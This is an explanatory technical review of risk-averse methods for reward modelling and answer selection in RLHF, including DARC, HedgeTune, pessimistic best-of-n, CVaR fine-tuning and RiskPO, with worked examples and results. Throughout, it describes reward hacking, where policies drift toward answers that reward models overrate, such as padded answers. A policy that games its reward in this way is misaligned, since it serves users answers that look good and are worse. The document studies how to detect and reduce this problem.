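The second correlation partly reflects how they produced the responses. The first model's scores were similar in both sets, so high disagreement in the adversarial set mostly meant a low score from the second model, which was usually right. A policy trained against the first model alone gets no extra reward for responses that the second would score low. It may instead produce responses with flaws that both models miss, which their disagreement would not reveal.

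Good calibration on held-out pairs offers little protection here, for the same reason that conformal coverage can fail: training changes how common each error is. Suppose that all responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model overrates 1% of them by one point. The average error on held-out responses is 0.01 points, which a calibration test would easily miss. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy makes each overrated response e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely relative to the others. The overrated share becomes

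(148 × 0.01) / (148 × 0.01 + 0.99) = 60%

and the average error rises to 0.6 points.

Now add a penalty that exactly cancels the error on every overrated response that the uncertainty estimate detects:

| Overrated responses detected | Share of the policy's responses that are still overrated |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 99% | 1.5% |

An uncertainty estimate that catches half of a reward model's rare errors removes much less than half of the problem, because the policy shifts toward the errors the estimate misses. A correlation between uncertainty and error averaged over ordinary responses doesn't show how many of the rare errors an estimate would catch.

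Afrin and Shihab's guarantees for ensembles have the same limitation. When a search adapts to earlier scores, the guarantees hold only if the ensemble's errors remain calibrated given the search's full history. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail in policy training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists how optimization amplifies estimation error among the field's most important open problems.

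Process reward models score partial solutions by predicting how likely a policy is to reach the right answer from a given step. The correct score can therefore change with the policy, but the model learns from one policy's attempts. If that policy succeeds from some step 80% of the time and the current policy succeeds only 50% of the time, a score of 0.8 is right for the first policy but 30 percentage points too high for the current one. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) found such overestimation when a weaker policy completed the solutions, and found more of it on unfamiliar problems. Collecting more labels from the original policy would not correct the error. Reward models that score finished responses avoid this problem because the quality of a finished response does not depend on which policy wrote it.

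## Risk measures applied to sampled answers

Suppose readers score an answer 1 if it delights them and 0 if it annoys them. Every answer from one policy delights half its readers and annoys the rest. A second policy delights everyone with half its answers and annoys everyone with the other half. Under either policy, a random reader of a random answer is equally likely to give a 1 or a 0.

Developers use "risk-averse" for methods that treat these policies in opposite ways. A risk measure over the possible scores of each answer penalizes every answer from the first policy and none from the second. A risk measure over answers, applied to their average scores, penalizes only the second policy, because its worst 10% of answers average 0, compared with 0.5 for the first. Most of the methods described so far use the spread of scores for a single answer.

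### Choosing among disputed answers

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also applies a risk measure to the scores of a single answer. The method changes how a system chooses among n sampled answers, without changing the policy. It gives each answer the value V = −τ · log(average of exp(−r/τ)), the entropic risk measure of its scores r. The mean score minus V is the risk premium, which is zero when all the scores are equal.

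The basic rule picks the answer with the highest V, which is the mean minus the premium. A stricter version first excludes answers whose premium exceeds a limit, unless that would exclude them all. A third version uses V minus λ times the premium, or equivalently the mean minus (1 + λ) times the premium. The last version, DARC-ε, takes all answers whose V is within ε of the highest and picks the one whose scores have the smallest standard deviation.

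Here are three answers, each with ratings from the same five people in the same order:

| Answer | Ratings | Mean | V at τ = 1 | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 4 | 8.8 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| B | 9, 9, 9, 8, 8 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

Ordinary best-of-n picks A, and the basic rule picks B. With ε = 0.5, DARC-ε picks C, although three people prefer B and nobody prefers C. The standard deviation also counts unusually good ratings as disagreement, so ε has to be small.

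### Where the disagreement estimate comes from

Ideally, several people would rate every candidate answer, but that would take too long in a live system. Zou and colleagues instead rewrite each answer several times in the same style, score the rewrites with a reward model, and use the standard deviation of those scores. Four to 16 rewrites added only about 1.5% to 3.2% to the total response time.

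This estimate measures how much a reward model's score depends on wording, which may have nothing to do with whether people disagree. In practice, its Spearman correlation with human disagreement is 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for average reward and length. It also identified 64% of the prompts in the top fifth for human disagreement, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers recommend it for screening but do not consider it a calibrated measure of disagreement.

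Scoring rewrites of an answer can easily miss reward model errors. If a reward model overrates padding and every rewrite keeps the padding, all the rewrites get similarly high scores. Zou and colleagues recognize this problem and also test rewrites that change an answer's length, formatting, and flattering or apologetic phrases.

### What the guarantee covers

The method's statistical guarantee assumes m independent human ratings of each answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all n answers at once:

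true average ≥ observed average − s · √(2L/m) − 7wL / (3(m − 1)), where L = log(2n/δ)

Here s is the standard deviation of the answer's ratings and w is the width of the rating scale. For 16 answers, ratings from 1 to 10 and δ = 0.05, the last term alone exceeds w when each answer has fewer than 17 ratings. With 100 ratings and s = 1, the bound is still 1.7 points below the observed average.

Zou and colleagues do not claim that the constants are tight. They use the bound to justify subtracting a multiple of s, since the last term is the same for every answer and cannot affect the choice. But the bound includes this penalty because the average of disputed ratings is harder to estimate, and the penalty shrinks as ratings accumulate. With unlimited ratings, the answer with the highest average would have the highest bound, however many people hated it. The penalty in V does not shrink as ratings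 accumulate, so the bound cannot justify it.

The guarantee does not cover scores from rewrites. For these scores, the researchers show only that the loss is limited if the means and spreads are nearly the same as human ratings would give.

### Average ratings and the worst prompts

To test the method, the researchers collected human ratings of answers to prompts from MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark. One group of annotators provided ratings that could guide selection, and a separate group evaluated the results.

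| Selection rule | Average, all prompts | Worst 10% of prompts | Average, disputed prompts | Worst 10% of disputed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7.56 | 6.73 | 7.62 | 6.10 |
| DARC, highest V | 7.84 | 7.36 | 8.18 | 7.43 |
| DARC, limit on premium | 7.83 | 7.46 | 8.11 | 7.35 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 7.62 | 8.34 | 7.60 |

The columns for the worst 10% give CVaR across prompts. None of these rules optimizes it directly, so improving it is better evidence than reducing the spread that the rules use.

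The higher average is more surprising, because if best-of-n's scores had matched the true average rating of every answer, no other rule could have achieved a higher average. The half-point gain implies that best-of-n chose some answers that its scores overrated, and that DARC-ε avoided many of them. The gain came mostly from disputed prompts. In the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, DARC-ε beat best-of-n on 51, tied on 45 and lost on 4. In the fifth with the least, it won on 11, tied on 80 and lost on 9.

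Automatic scoring would not have shown this improvement. In a separate test on MT-Bench with Llama-3.1-8B, the average reward model score was slightly lower for DARC-ε (4.46) than for best-of-n (4.53).

The method also helped a policy trained with a version of DPO designed for noisy labels. The average rating for the worst 10% of prompts rose from 7.20 to 7.60, while the overall average fell only from 8.17 to 8.15.

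### Pessimism about reward model errors

Other cautious versions of best-of-n address reward model errors without estimating whether people disagree. The simplest is to sample fewer answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, uses answers with both proxy and true scores to find the best n.

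For example, suppose that an answer's true quality equals its percentile on the proxy score, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The expected quality of the chosen answer is then

n/(n + 1) · 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

This peaks at 0.62 when n is 4 and falls to 0.04 when n is 64. The method needs true scores only once, for calibration, and a slower but better judge could supply them. But using the same n for every prompt cannot separate good high-scoring answers from overrated ones.

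Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the loss from reward errors under best-of-n can grow in proportion to √n. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to give each answer the probability

π₀(y|x) · max(0, (r − c)/β)

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability rises in a straight line with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. Suppose that 1% of the starting policy's answers score 2 and the rest score 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives a high-scoring answer 99.6% of the time, while this rule does so only 10.9% of the time.

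The rule penalizes all rare answers equally, without estimating which scores are wrong, so it helps when high scores are errors but wastes good answers when they are right. In a test on school math problems with 8,192 samples, best-of-n with the weakest of four reward models left accuracy 5.6% below that of the starting policy, while the new rule left it 0.9% above. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained slightly more, 13.1% against 12.4%. The researchers chose the best β for their method and note that many of the differences were not statistically significant.

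Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that rule too conservative and estimate a separate penalty for each answer. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. The network does this badly on unusual answers, so its squared error measures unfamiliarity. The system picks the answer for which the reward minus λ times this error is highest. A network that reproduced the features more accurately worked slightly worse, probably because it was also more accurate on unusual answers.

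The researchers trained the network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

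The penalty alone picks the most typical answer. It did almost as well as the penalty and reward model combined on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks, so adding the reward model helped little or reduced accuracy. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was a long, wrong solution without the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple-choice, so an accuracy of 1.7% is worse than guessing and suggests that many selected answers were in the wrong format.

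In the human evaluation by Zou and colleagues, HedgeTune had an average rating of 7.79 and the unfamiliarity penalty 7.82, both between best-of-n and DARC-ε. Correcting reward model errors may therefore account for much of DARC's advantage in average ratings.

### Training on the worst answers

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, apply a risk measure across answers instead, to make a policy write less toxic text. Each answer has a single reward R from a fixed reward model, and training maximizes the CVaR of these rewards, their average over the worst fraction α of the policy's answers:

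maximize E[R | R ≤ q_α]

where q_α is the reward at the α quantile. In practice, each training step generates a batch of answers to different prompts and runs PPO on the ones with the lowest rewards.

If training used only the worst answers from the beginning, the policy would have few successes to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start with a model already fine-tuned on positive or harmless text, and phase in the risk measure. For example, if training lasts 200 steps and α is 0.4, the first 30 steps might use every answer. The share of answers used would then fall linearly to 40% at step 190 and stay there.

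The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small and now very old model. It had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone and continue online comments and other web text without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
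| Online comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

On comments and web text, the differences between the two kinds of RLHF are large compared with the variation among three training runs. The difference on movie reviews is less certain, because the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51. In a single run with GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the risk-averse method also did better on reviews, at −1.11 against −1.51.

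These figures measure performance on the hardest prompts, which isn't quite what the objective describes. A policy could handle toxic prompts well and still give a vile answer to one ordinary prompt in a thousand. Reporting the average score of the worst 1% of all answers would reveal such failures.

The risk-averse policy also had better average scores than ordinary RLHF in plots that sort prompts by difficulty, with the largest gains on the most negative or toxic prompts. On movie reviews, reducing α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised its average reward from 1.57 to 1.76. A policy trained to maximize the average should have the highest average, so ordinary RLHF had evidently not reached the best average available. The risk-averse policy may have moved further from its starting model. It predicted a fixed set of positive texts slightly worse, with a perplexity of 47.4 against 44.3, which Chaudhary and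 colleagues suggest is due to more aggressive changes to the model.

Each of these policies has one fixed level of risk aversion. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a single policy that takes the level as an input, so a user can adjust it without retraining.

### When every score is certain and wrong

Automatic classifiers scored the text in these experiments, and their scores can be misleading. One prompt was a review that described a television movie as horrendous and cheap. The risk-averse policy continued it by praising the casting and acting. A person would probably find the resulting review incoherent, but the continuation scored 0.29, compared with −2.84 for ordinary RLHF.

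CVaR across answers does not protect against such errors. Suppose one policy pads all its answers, which are truly worth 0.2 each, and all five reward models in an ensemble score them 0.9. Another policy writes plain answers, 90% worth 0.75 and 10% worth 0.35, and all five models score these correctly. The middle column shows what changes if one of the five models scores the padded answers correctly, at 0.2.

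| Measure | Padded, five models fooled | Padded, four models fooled | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| CVaR at 10%, across answers | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Lowest of the five scores, averaged across answers | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| True average quality | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| True quality of the worst 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

When all five reward models overrate padded answers, the padded policy leads by 0.19 points on the average score and by 0.55 points on CVaR. CVaR makes the error worse because the padded answers are consistently overrated, while the plain ones include some accurate low scores. When four models overrate padding, CVaR still favors the padded policy. Taking the lowest score for each answer corrects the error in that case, but not when all five models overrate padding.

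### Learning from hard questions

If a program can check each answer against the correct one, the reward is hardly in doubt. A risk measure across answers can instead direct training toward questions that the policy often gets wrong. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to address a weakness of GRPO. GRPO compares answers to the same question with one another, so it learns nothing from a question when all the answers are wrong.

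A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so rewards for single answers have no useful quantiles. RiskPO groups five questions into a bundle and adds up the rewards, which gives a score from 0 to 5. The policy writes several answers to each question, and the program shuffles them into bundles so that each answer appears in exactly one. With R for a bundle's score, the objective is

(1 + ω) · (contribution to the average of R from the lowest 20% of bundles) + (contribution from the next 60%)

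where a larger ω puts more weight on the lowest scores. The top 20% contribute nothing. For example, if the two cutoffs are at scores of 1 and 4 and ω is 1, the advantages for scores of 0 to 5 are −5, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 0. Training discourages the answers in bad bundles and ignores the difference between four correct answers and five.

Ren and colleagues argue that bundling restores a training signal on questions that the policy always gets wrong. Answers to those questions do receive nonzero advantages, but the advantages vary only because of the other four questions in the bundle, so they don't indicate which wrong answer came closest. A more plausible benefit is that training keeps the policy's answers varied. The researchers prove that, under an assumption about the model's confidence on easy and hard questions, their objective preserves more variety than maximizing the mean does. In their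 experiments, variety collapsed early under GRPO and stayed much higher under RiskPO.

On six sets of hard math problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with RiskPO answered an average of 46.7% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. RiskPO's largest gain over DAPO was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where it scored 33.3% against 26.6%. On the 2025 exam, it scored 33.3% against 30.0%. Each exam has only 30 questions, so these leads amount to two questions and one, respectively. On easier math, programming and geometry, RiskPO led DAPO by at most one percentage point. During training, its average reward was almost the same as GRPO's, but its average over the lowest-scoring bundles was clearly higher.

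Bundling seems to matter as much as the risk measure. Without bundling, RiskPO averaged 65.8% on two sets of easier math problems, below GRPO's 66.6%, while bundles of five raised the average to 68.3%. When the objective was reversed so that the best bundles counted most, with other settings unchanged, accuracy on one of the two sets stalled at about 54%, while the risk-averse version reached 56%. This suggests that emphasizing low scores also helps.
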